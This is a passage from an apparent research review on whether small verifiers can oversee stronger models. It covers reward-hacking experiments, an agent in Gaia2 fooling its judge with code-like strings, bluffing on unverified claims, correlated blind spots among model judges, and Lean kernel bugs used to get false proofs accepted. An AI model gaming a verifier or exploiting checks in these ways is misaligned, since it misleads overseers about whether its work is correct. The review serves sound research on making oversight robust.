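The two keywords had such different effects because of the habits that came with them. A model that learned to open with "Certainly" still worked through the sum. A model rewarded for "python" wrote a short program and then made up its output, because it couldn't run the code. In one example, it answered the sum above with −33.054, when the correct answer is 79.637.

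Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 60 three-word triggers to see what makes training collapse. It collapsed when a trigger was already common and tended to appear in worse answers. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of answers before training, and rewarding it produced a model that repeated its instructions and got 2% of problems right. "Let me verify" also tended to appear in worse answers, but only 5.9% of answers contained it before training. It faded away during training, and the model got 89% of problems right.

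A trigger that works only some of the time is also less dangerous. When the verifier accepted "python" answers 80% of the time, training slowed greatly but did not fully collapse. At 50%, the models did not learn the exploit. A plausible reason is that a correct answer always earned the full reward, while a wrong answer with the trigger earned half of it on average.

The initial false positive rate poorly predicted the damage. In one test, the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer, either too high or too low. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, yet the models ended up worse than when it accepted near misses on both sides.

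Using a perfect verifier for one step in ten mostly repaired the runs that had stalled, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it for half the steps. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work.

The same pattern appeared in a model with 32 billion parameters. But the researchers planted every flaw, so their results show how exploiting a flaw affects training. They don't measure how often small verifiers have such flaws.

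### Verifiers with flaws of their own

Language models used as judges often have such flaws, and many accept some responses with no meaningful content. A judge can also do well on a fixed test and still be a bad reward for training. Egashira and colleagues describe work by Huang and colleagues in which model-based verifiers judged a fixed set of math answers more accurately than rule-based ones but were easier to hack, so provers trained against them ended up worse.

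Plesner and colleagues compared two verifiers that predicted, without running a program, whether it would pass its tests. With a 30-billion-parameter verifier, their 8-billion-parameter prover reached a best score of 0.871, close to the 0.900 it reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter verifier, half the prover's size, the prover reached only 0.704. They ran each comparison once, and the results don't show whether the prover exploited the smaller verifier or just learned from a noisier signal.

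Flaws that occur naturally in a verifier don't always do lasting harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines false positives that were already present, rather than planted, in unit tests developers use. In the research on leaky tests that Gupta and Joshi cover, the flaws inflated the training reward but did not affect accuracy on new problems.

Relying heavily on a flawed verifier can worsen results even without training. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, used verifiers to choose which partial solutions a model should continue. This beat plain sampling with one solution per problem but fell behind with 32. The gap at 32 was about 20 percentage points for one type of verifier on competition problems, mostly because the verifier had discarded every partial solution that could have succeeded. The gap was larger on harder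 and less familiar problems. Their measure counts a problem as solved if any of the solutions is right, which favors plain sampling because someone still has to pick out the right one.

### Training against a rubric

The most detailed evidence of a prover exploiting a realistic verifier comes from Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained provers to answer open-ended questions in medicine and science. Each question came with a rubric, a weighted list of things a good answer should do. The verifier marked each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward was the weighted share marked as met.

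The main prover was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In both medicine and science, one run used GPT-4o-mini as a weak verifier and another used GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. As a reference, the researchers used a panel of three stronger judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which played no part in training. On the untrained prover's answers, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of criteria in medicine and 76% in science, while the strong one agreed on 92% in both.

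Every 25 training steps, the researchers tested the prover on the same 300 questions per subject and looked for criteria that the verifier credited now but had not credited at the previous test. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits that all three panel judges reject:

exploitation rate = Σ wNR / Σ wN.

The sum runs over all criteria, and w is a criterion's weight. N is 1 if the credit is new, and R is 1 if all three judges reject it; each is 0 otherwise. If the verifier newly credits 100 equally weighted criteria and all three judges reject 39 of them, the rate is 39%.

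Under the weak verifier, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The verifier's scores rose sharply, while the panel's improved much less and then levelled off. Under the strong verifier, the verifier's and panel's scores stayed close. The exploitation rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

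A separate test suggests that the answers of the prover trained against the weak verifier got worse. The rising exploitation rate alone doesn't establish this, because it could partly mean that the prover was running out of real improvements, which would make wrong credits a larger share of the new ones. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, this prover peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gains by step 450. A measure computed from the prover alone, without any verifier, peaked at around the same time as the panel's scores. The prover trained against the strong verifier kept nearly all of its gains.

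The wrong credits under the strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, are harder to interpret. On a separate set of answers graded by medical and science experts, it agreed with the experts about as often as the panel's judges did. Some of the 15% to 28% may therefore be ordinary disagreement between comparable judges. This is less likely because a credit counted as wrong only if all three judges rejected it, and Mahmoud and colleagues regard their rates as lower bounds.

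### The same mistakes, more often

Across the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the verifier wrongly gave credit, and had language models sort them by cause. In 36.0%, the criterion required several things and the answer supplied only some of them. In 34.6%, the verifier credited something the answer only implied or left out. In the other 29.4%, it accepted something too loosely related, such as a mention of the right topic in place of the specific claim.

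The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the mix was nearly the same for both and barely changed over training or between subjects. At this level of detail, the prover was finding more opportunities for mistakes that the verifier already made, rather than inventing new kinds of deception. That gives some hope to advocates of adversarial training, since developers could collect examples of these mistakes before training starts. But the strong verifier's mistakes had the same causes, so they may be hard to eliminate.

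The researchers repeated the medical run under the weak verifier with provers of 14 billion and 32 billion parameters. The larger provers got better scores from the panel, but for all three sizes the exploitation rate began near 39% and rose by about 25 points. This counts against the idea that bigger provers exploit a verifier more, though the test had only one run per size and covered less than a fivefold range of sizes within one model family. The verifier, GPT-4o-mini, is probably more capable than the 7-billion-parameter prover, so a verifier doesn't have to be weaker than its prover to be vulnerable.

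Some problems remained even with better verification. In medicine, the panel of three models, judging with the rubric, preferred the answers of the prover trained against the strong verifier on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained prover's answers were more complete, but also less accurate and much more padded. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and little of it penalised errors, so even a verifier that applied such a rubric perfectly would reward adding content much more than avoiding errors.

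### An exploit that developers fixed

In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) describe an exploit that Meta's researchers encountered while building a benchmark for AI agents. An agent carries out tasks on a simulated phone, and a verifier compares its actions with a reference solution. The verifier checks details such as an email's ID exactly, but it uses a language model to judge free text.

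When an early version of this verifier served as the reward, the agent learned to exploit it in search tasks, where the agent only had to send one final answer. It began filling that answer with strings that looked like increasingly complex code, which led the verifier to accept wrong answers. Adding a general check on the style of the text stopped the hacking in follow-up experiments.

The agent found this exploit without being told to deceive, as the pessimists would expect. But a single check that wasn't specific to any task stopped it, at least for as long as those experiments ran. The fix also depended on people noticing the problem.

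### When honest work pays better

A more capable prover may have less reason to exploit a verifier, because it can earn more by doing the task properly. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied this in *Honesty Is a Race*, where a model has to say whether a Python function is correct. If the model says the function has a bug, it must give an input on which the function fails, and it earns a reward r only if a program confirms the failure. If it says the function is correct, it earns a smaller reward b without any check, even if it is bluffing and the function has a bug.

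Suppose the function has a bug, and the model's attempts to demonstrate one succeed with probability p. If a successful demonstration earns a reward of r, an honest attempt earns pr on average. A bluff earns b, so training should preserve honest attempts when pr is greater than b. One of their models had a success rate of 0.735 before this training, so r had to be at least 1.36 times b.

They tested the rule on code, logic puzzles and grade-school math problems where the model could say "I don't know". No run that began with pr above b ended with the model bluffing nearly all the time. Some runs that began with pr slightly below b also recovered, because training made honest attempts succeed more often. On one set of logic puzzles, four runs that began with pr at 95% of b first slid towards bluffing and then recovered, ending 68% to 85% honest. Four control runs all collapsed into bluffing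 when honest answers earned a random reward with the same starting average, so that improving did not raise the reward.

Raising the success rate beforehand also helped. On harder puzzles, all three runs of a better-trained model stayed honest at a payoff where all three runs of the original model had failed to. But rewarding honesty too heavily backfired, and when pr was three times b, two code models called about half of all correct programs buggy.

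These results weaken the claim that a better prover will necessarily be more inclined to exploit its verifier. But the models had fewer than 4 billion parameters, and an exact program checked their evidence, so a false demonstration of a bug could never pass. A small language model checking written arguments might accept a false one. And on problems too hard for the prover, honest attempts rarely succeed, so even an unreliable exploit can earn more reward.

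Apart from the repair to Gaia2's verifier, the verifiers in these training runs were not updated in response to the prover's exploits. The results are therefore strong evidence against relying on a frozen verifier with flaws the prover can find. Extending the case to a verifier that keeps learning would also require evidence that the prover can find new exploits faster than developers can train the verifier to reject them.

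## The case that the verifier must improve along with the prover

Some researchers agree with the pessimists that a prover in training will outgrow a frozen verifier, but they think developers can improve the verifier just as quickly by retraining it on each new prover's answers and using more computation for every check. Gupta and Joshi's survey supports the claim about frozen verifiers. They conclude that a verifier's errors change as the prover improves, so its accuracy before training reveals little about its accuracy later.

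Retraining the verifier requires new ground-truth labels, which are hard to get for mathematical proofs. A proof often has no final number to compare with an answer key, and experts need more time to mark proofs as the mistakes become subtler. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that writes and checks proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the developers eventually got the labels by running the verifier itself many times on each proof.

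### Rewarding the verifier for finding real faults

Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 competition problems and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs. Mathematical experts then scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 to complete and rigorous proofs, 0.5 to sound proofs with minor errors or gaps, and 0 to proofs with a fatal flaw.

The verifier reads a problem and a proof, describes any faults it finds, and gives a score on the same scale. As long as it follows the required format, its reward is

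1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|.

If the expert gave a proof 0 and the verifier gives it 0.5, for example, the reward is 0.5.

This reward ignores the description of the faults, so the verifier can earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and citing a fault that doesn't exist. Other models also reach correct verdicts for bad reasons. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), the share of flawed proofs that models correctly rejected fell by an average of 12.3 percentage points when their reasons also had to match those of experts.

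To close the loophole, Shao and colleagues had experts rate the verifier's analyses and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict these ratings. It judges whether the faults an analysis reports are real and whether they justify the score. They then retrained the verifier with its old reward multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating, so an analysis rated 0 gets no reward even if its score is right.

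The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its proof scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier produced those ratings, and they were part of the verifier's reward. The ratings could have risen the same way if the verifier had learned to write false criticisms that convinced the meta-verifier. Shao and colleagues don't report how experts rated the improved analyses.

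### Rewarding the prover for admitting faults

The verifier's score then served as the reward for training a prover. When Shao and colleagues asked this prover to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. They therefore changed the reward to

0.76 × (verifier's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (quality of the self-assessment).

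The quality of the self-assessment is the meta-verifier's rating of the prover's reasons multiplied by a measure of how close the prover's score for its own proof is to the verifier's score. If the meta-verifier accepts the reasons, the rewards are as follows.

| Proof | Verifier's score | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Flawed, and the verifier finds the flaw | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
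| Flawed, and the verifier finds the flaw | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Flawed, but the verifier misses the flaw | 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Flawed, but the verifier misses the flaw | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The prover has an incentive to admit only the flaws that the verifier can find, because it does better by calling a proof correct when the verifier misses the flaw. This makes it more important to keep improving the verifier.

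### Labelling new proofs without experts

As the prover improved, it wrote proofs whose flaws the verifier could miss in a single attempt. These were the most useful proofs for retraining, but also the slowest for experts to mark. Shao and colleagues first sped up the marking by showing experts several of the verifier's analyses of each proof. They noticed that more analyses made it likelier that one would catch a real flaw, and that confirming a proposed flaw was easier than finding one. This led them to an automatic rule:

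1. The verifier writes n separate analyses of the proof.
2. The meta-verifier judges each analysis that reports a fault m times. The analysis counts as valid if most of these judgements confirm it.
3. If at least k of the analyses that gave the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score as its label. If no analysis has a confirmed fault, the label is 1. In all other cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to experts.

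Suppose n is 16, m is 5 and k is 3. Twelve analyses find nothing wrong with a proof, and four give it a score of 0. If the meta-verifier confirms three or four of those, the label is 0. If it confirms one or two, the proof goes to an expert or is thrown out. If it confirms none, the label is 1.

In the last two rounds of training, this rule replaced human marking entirely. Shao and colleagues write that the automatic labels "aligned well with expert judgments", but give no figure for the agreement. Such agreement can vary widely. *ProofVerifier* (2026), which used other models to label proofs, compared small batches of its labels with human judgements and found 87% agreement in one batch but only 50% in another.

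Flaws that all n analyses miss matter most here. The rule labels a proof with such a flaw 1, so retraining on these labels would reward the next verifier for accepting the proof and reinforce the mistake.

### How well the system did in competitions

For the hardest problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs and then 64 analyses of each. It used the analyses to revise the best proofs and repeated the process up to 16 times, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 of its analyses. Experts then graded the highest-scoring proof for each problem.

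The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It solved four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and earned partial credit on another. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, it solved 11 of 12 problems and scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90.

These results show that a language model's verdicts can guide another model to proofs that experts accept, without an answer key or a formal proof checker. They provide much less evidence about soundness. Each of the 20 fully solved problems had a proof that passed all 64 checks, and on the other four the model usually identified real flaws in its own proof. But if 5% of flawed proofs always passed, a sample of four flawed proofs would include at least one of them only about 19% of the time.

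### Repeated checks and shared blind spots

The labelling rule and the competition search both depend on many analyses finding flaws that a single analysis would miss. Suppose each analysis finds the flaw in a bad proof with probability 0.2. If the analyses are independent, the chance that all 64 miss it is 0.8^64, less than one in a million.

Now suppose that 5% of flawed proofs fall into a blind spot that all the analyses share, and that for the other 95% everything is as before. The share of flawed proofs that pass n analyses is then

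0.05 + 0.95 × 0.8ⁿ.

| Number of analyses | Flawed proofs that pass, no blind spot | Flawed proofs that pass, 5% blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 81% |
| 8 | 17% | 21% |
| 16 | 2.8% | 7.7% |
| 64 | less than 0.0001% | 5.0% |

However many analyses the developer adds, at least 5% of flawed proofs always pass.

Repeated checking also produces false objections to correct proofs. If each analysis has a 2% chance of reporting a nonexistent fault, 73% of correct proofs will receive at least one false objection in 64 attempts, so a verifier can't simply reject every proof that draws an objection. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, tested that rule with 16 judgements per proof, and it wrongly rejected more than 10% of correct proofs on both undergraduate competition problems and research-level ones. They then rejected a proof only if enough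 judgements were negative, and tried up to 64 judgements. The results mostly stopped improving within the first few dozen.

Several experiments have measured how much models' errors overlap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most often chosen by 100 people. If the average correlation between the errors of k judges is r, they carry about as much information as

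k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent judges. Kohli found an average correlation of 0.391, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on the same 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, instead of the 99.99% that independence would predict. Items that people also found difficult explained only a small part of the shortfall. Judging sentence pairs is very different from checking proofs, so the numbers may not carry over.

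More capable judges may share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better. Among ten judges built from five small open models, the average correlation between judges was 0.21, so the ten provided as much evidence as about 3.5 independent judges. The average correlation was 0.56 among GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, so the three provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

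DeepSeek's analyses all come from one model, so their errors probably overlap more than those of different models would. Even when Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from the same model with different random seeds, the judges had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports that ordinary model checkers consistently missed the flaws in ten invalid proofs over three trials, and attributes this to systematic weaknesses in reasoning rather than chance.

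*VeriHarness* (2026) illustrates such blind spots. There, a model challenged claims that all ten of its runs on a task agreed on. Of the shared errors that survived the challenge, 70% involved the right quantity but the wrong definition, time period or version of a source.

Whether majority voting helps depends on the task. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed the verdicts of eight model judges on answers to competition mathematics problems. At least six of the eight accepted a third of the wrong answers. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of one raised acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. The ratio of the two rates, T/F, therefore fell from 1.84 to 1.79, which made acceptance slightly weaker evidence that an answer was right. On graduate-level science questions, the same change cut acceptance of wrong answers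 by a quarter. Majority voting reinforces the verdict most judges already tend to give, so it helps only when most of them tend to be right.

Letting a verifier reason longer may be a better use of computation than running it several times. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), longer reasoning raised the open model gpt-oss-120B's score from 61 to 75 out of 100 on a measure that combines how often it accepts correct steps and how often it rejects incorrect ones. Running separate checks in parallel brought no substantial gain.

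### Frozen and updated verifiers compared

Shao and colleagues did not compare their verifier with one they had stopped updating. Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, ran such a comparison in test-time reinforcement learning, a method in which a model trains on problems without an answer key and usually treats its own most common answer as correct.

A single model with 4 billion parameters acted as both prover and verifier. It wrote many solutions to each problem. If at least 60% of them gave the same answer, that answer became the label for training both roles. If the most common answer had less than 40% of the vote, the verifier checked each of the top five answers eight times, and the label was the most common answer that passed more than half of its checks. If no answer did, the training program skipped the problem. If the most common answer had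 between 40% and 60% of the vote, it became the label for the prover alone.

The table gives the results on problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination.

| | Correct on a single attempt | At least one of 16 attempts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.8% | 31.6% |
| After training with a frozen verifier | 9.8% | 28.8% |
| After training with an updated verifier | 18.2% | 47.0% |

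With a frozen verifier, the model barely improved on single attempts and got worse over 16 attempts. It also did worse than with an updated verifier on the other four benchmarks in the comparison. The frozen verifier's error rate climbed above 35% during training, while the updated verifier's fell. These results agree with the toy experiment in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, where correcting the verifier each round also raised true reward.

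However, the two roles in this comparison shared the same weights, so practice at checking answers may have directly improved the model's ability to solve problems. Some of the benefit of updating the verifier could therefore have come from this practice rather than from better verdicts. Joint training can also collapse, so updating the verifier does not guarantee that it will keep up with the prover.

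### A verifier as strong as its prover

The main objection to using DeepSeekMath-V2 as evidence here is that its verifier wasn't small. In each round, Shao and colleagues trained the verifier first and then started the prover from the verifier's weights. From the second round on, the new verifier started from a model that could both prove and verify. In the competition search, one model both wrote and checked the proofs. The results therefore show that a model can usefully check the work of a similarly capable model, not that a small verifier can check a much stronger prover.

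The shared weights may make checking easier in one respect, because the verifier probably knows every technique the prover uses. But they also make shared blind spots more likely. If the prover makes a false step because it misunderstands a theorem, a verifier built from the same weights may misunderstand the theorem in the same way.

If a verifier stays reliable only by becoming as capable as the prover, developers lose the savings that made a small one attractive. The approach also has no obvious equivalent for human overseers, whom the small verifier was partly meant to represent, because developers can't retrain people every few weeks as they can a model.

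### Whether many cheap checks can replace size

Defenders of small verifiers can reply that a verifier doesn't need to match the prover's ability if it can divide the work into many easy checks. The strongest evidence comes from Nie and colleagues, who deliberately used two fairly weak models, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5 mini, as verifiers. The flawed solutions in their undergraduate competition set came from frontier models.

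Their method separates searching for faults from confirming them, much as DeepSeek's labelling rule does. The verifier splits a proof into parts, splits those parts again, and looks for faults in the whole proof and in every part. It then judges 16 times whether each proposed fault is real and whether it invalidates the proof. The proof fails if a large enough share of the judgements on any one fault confirm it.

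The table gives the share of flawed proofs that gpt-oss-120b rejected when it could wrongly reject no more than 5% of correct ones.

| Method | Undergraduate competition | Research-level problems |
|---|---|---|
| 16 judgements of the whole proof | 38.4% | 35.9% |
| Separate search and confirmation | 70.4% | 58.0% |
| The same, after training the model to confirm faults | 89.6% | 62.3% |

More computation doesn't explain the improvement. With about 128,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per competition proof, judging the whole proof repeatedly rejected 41.4% of flawed proofs, while searching for errors and confirming them separately rejected 86.2%. Nie and colleagues chose the rejection thresholds using correct proofs from the test set, so the verifier might wrongly reject more than 5% of correct proofs on new problems.

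The training also improved results on research-level problems, even though it included none. This supports the idea that developers can keep improving a verifier without making it larger. But to label proposed faults, the researchers gave the models reference solutions, which a developer wouldn't have for unsolved problems.

After training, 38% of flawed research-level proofs still passed. On a third set of problems, training did not help because the untrained model already confirmed nearly all the flaws that the search found. The remaining flawed proofs passed because the search missed their flaws, and better confirmation cannot catch flaws that the search misses.

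Different verifiers can also be combined. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) introduced Weaver, which merges the scores of many weak verifiers. It improved on the best single verifier by up to 8.5% and allowed smaller models to match larger ones. However, Iyengar found that its advantage depended on the subject. When selecting among several answers in competition mathematics, Weaver picked a correct one 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for model judges. On graduate-level science questions, it did so only about 43% of the time, worse than a single verdict from one judge.

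Adding small verifiers to a group of large ones may make the group's errors more independent without making its verdicts more accurate. In experiments by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of small open models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of frontier models. Adding five small judges to six frontier ones doubled the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for three frontier judges alone.

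Even several verifiers with unrelated blind spots may not be enough if those blind spots are large. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) reports a simulation in which a single verifier had a blind-spot rate of 76%, counting wrong acceptances both inside and outside the region where it was weak. With four verifiers whose weak regions were independent, any one of which could reject an answer, the rate fell only to 40%.

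None of these experiments trained a prover against the combined checks. Using many checks would make exploits rarer and therefore harder for a prover to find. But if the prover did find a kind of flawed proof that passes every check, training would reinforce such proofs, and repeating the same checks would not catch them.

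## The case for changing the task so that a weak verifier is enough

Most of the verifiers discussed so far had to interpret another model's prose. Some researchers would avoid this by having the prover give its evidence in a form that leaves only simple steps to check. If every step is easy enough, the size of the verifier hardly matters. Kim and Lee's translator moved slightly in this direction, but it still produced prose.

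### Proofs that a small program can check

The clearest success comes from Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. To prove in Lean that the square of an odd number is odd, a prover starts with the number 2k + 1 and must supply a whole number m such that (2k + 1)² = 2m + 1. It can find the answer, m = 2k² + 2k, by any method. Lean then expands the proof into elementary logical steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows one of a fixed set of rules.

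A more capable prover can find longer and stranger proofs, but it can't make a rule apply where it doesn't. The kernel's verdict on a step doesn't depend on who wrote it, just as the result of dividing by a proposed factor doesn't depend on who proposed it. Checking also takes little processor time. In Lean's Kernel Arena, a public test of 36 checkers, the official kernel took about 34 minutes of processor time to recheck Mathlib, the main library of mathematics written in Lean. The fastest checker took about a minute.

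On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the primes are distributed. He found it with the company's model Claude, and it runs to about 17 million lines of Lean. No human could digest that much code, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explained, but a kernel can check it. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed that the proof was correct. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they used several checkers, including two that are formally proven never to accept an incorrect proof. They ran the checks on an export of the proof so that any malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere.

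These precautions were sensible, because a kernel is software and can have bugs. Lean's release notes (2026) describe one that Patrick Hulin found in July with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug could let a malicious program in the same process as the kernel get any theorem accepted, but it did not affect the recommended procedure for checking untrusted proofs.

A second bug that month did affect this procedure. Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. According to the developers' account, *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the proof exploited a mistake in how the kernel handled certain nested data types. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of a contradiction, and the developers had a fix ready an hour after his report.

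A separate checker called nanoda did not have this bug. But according to Lean's release notes, a single proof can exploit both the kernel's bug and an unrelated bug in nanoda, as Kumar demonstrated. When two checkers have different bugs, an accidental error is unlikely to get past both, but a prover that searches for weaknesses can exploit both bugs together. Still, such a bug has an exact cause, and once developers fix it, no prover can use it again, whereas retraining a language model on examples of an exploit does not guarantee that the exploit will stop working.

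Provers in training can also find loopholes in the software around the kernel. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug that made older versions of Lean report success for proofs the kernel had never properly checked. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained by reinforcement learning, relied on this bug.

### Proving the wrong statement

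Even a perfect kernel certifies only that a proof establishes the given formal statement. Someone still has to check that this statement matches the intended claim.

For the Riemann hypothesis, this was fairly easy. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) gave a formal statement of it more than a year before the proof. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), reviewers used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly the version in Mathlib, and the proof assumed only Lean's three standard axioms. People therefore had to judge a short statement and its definitions instead of 17 million lines.

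Statements that nobody has examined so closely are often wrong. Lean's conventions can change a problem's meaning without warning. For example, Lean defines 2/0 as 0, and 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers. Other errors come from the translation. One problem in an early version of CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, required that no number smaller than N be a period of a certain sequence. The translator forgot to exclude zero, which Lean's definition counts as a period. No N could meet the condition, and since anything follows from a contradiction, a prover could "solve" the problem in a few words.

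Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks for such defects on 13 versions of five collections of Lean problems. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, and 398 of them came with a machine-checked proof that something was wrong. The table gives the results for one version of each collection.

| Collection | Problems | Warnings | Proven defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 |
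| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| ProofNet (original) | 371 | 82 | 5 |
| miniF2F (version v2c) | 488 | 193 | 8 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 |
| All 13 versions | 10,318 | 4,833 | 398 |

Many of the versions are copies or subsets of one another, so the totals count some problems several times and are not error rates. Half of the proven defects come from 199 axioms or similar placeholders in ProverBench, which let a prover cite a claim instead of proving it.

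The automatic checks also miss most errors of meaning. They proved only five defects in the original ProofNet, but *Ground False*, a second audit, examined 367 ProofNet statements and found that 104 were mathematically false. Another 100 were not false but did not match the original problem, so 56% had one of these two faults. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* also found discrepancies in more than half of the miniF2F problems.

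Finding these errors takes judgement, so a smaller version of the original problem remains. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to look for mismatches between formal and informal statements, it found 91% of the known ones. But only 24% of its warnings were right, so a person would have to check about four warnings to find one real error.

Specification errors can make a prover look better or worse than it is. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that had been impossible to prove, and two provers that had solved none of them then solved three and two, respectively. A statement that is too weak can instead produce a false positive. Aristotle, an AI system built by the company Harmonic, proved a weaker version of one of Paul Erdős's problems than Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed the mistranslation until the system found a trivial proof. Training that rewards a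 prover for such proofs will reinforce them, even if the kernel is sound.

This matters most when a model does the translating. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that translates informal answers into formal statements and then tries to prove them. Only 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct.

### Questioning a prover over several rounds

For most tasks, no one knows how to write a formal statement. A weak verifier might still be able to ask the prover for details and check some of them instead of judging the whole argument.

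Zhang and colleagues give the example of an organiser checking whether a conference schedule has any conflicts. The schedule must meet J requirements about speakers and rooms, and the organiser picks one requirement at random and checks it against fixed records. If there is a conflict, the check exposes it with probability at least 1/J, whatever the prover says. Zhang and colleagues prove that if each round has a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, and a known maximum rate of mistakes by the person checking, the organiser can cap the chance of ever accepting a false claim. The cap holds even if the prover adapts its answers to the questions.

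How much this helps depends on how far an error spreads. Suppose the schedule violates one of its 20 requirements. Each random check has a 95% chance of missing the violation, so the organiser needs 59 checks to bring the overall chance of missing it below 5%. Checking all 20 requirements in order would be quicker.

Matrix multiplication allows a much better test. Suppose a prover claims that the product of two large matrices A and B is C. In Freivalds' check, the verifier picks a random list r of zeros and ones, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. That takes far less work than multiplying A by B. If C is wrong anywhere, the two results differ at least half the time, so a wrong answer passes five independent checks at most about 3% of the time. The check works because multiplying by a random list combines entries from across C, so an error anywhere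 can change the result.

Extra checks also lead to more false rejections, as repeated analyses of a proof do. If the person makes a mistake in 2% of checks, a true claim passes five checks about 90% of the time, but passes 59 checks only about 30% of the time. A good protocol therefore needs checks that are easy and likely to expose an error.

### Setting two provers against each other

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, a second prover searches for errors in the first prover's work. Suppose the first prover claims that a calculation with 1,024 steps gives a certain result. It states the intermediate result after step 512. If the final result is wrong, at least one half of the calculation contains an error, and the second prover says which. They then split that half in the same way. After ten exchanges they disagree about a single step, and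 the verifier only has to check that step.

In complexity theory, a weak verifier that reads one message from one prover can settle the problems in NP, where every true claim has a short proof. With many rounds of debate, it can settle those in PSPACE, the class of all problems a computer can solve with a limited amount of memory, however long it takes. Most researchers believe PSPACE is much larger than NP. A verifier that can choose its questions at random can also reach PSPACE by questioning a single prover over many rounds.

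These results assume ideal players, but experiments offer some support for debate. Zhang and colleagues report that in several studies, both human and model judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, in which a judge questions one model that argues for the wrong answer half the time. In one of these studies, by Kenton and colleagues, debate improved only a little on a judge working alone, according to Hammond and Adam-Day. In another, by Arnesen and colleagues, training the models to persuade the judge made judges more accurate in debate but not in consultancy. This is encouraging because the same training can make an ordinary verifier unreliable.

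### Neural interactive proofs

In the 2021 game of Anil and colleagues, the prover sends one message and the verifier decides without any further exchange. Hammond and Adam-Day point out that this limits the game to problems in NP. The game's equilibria also don't always match valid proof systems. Suppose one verifier is wrong 10% of the time on every problem, while another is always right on 95% of problems but can always be fooled by a prover on the other 5%. A game that rewards average accuracy favours the second verifier because its average error is lower. But a valid proof system has to limit the chance of error on every problem, and only the first verifier does.

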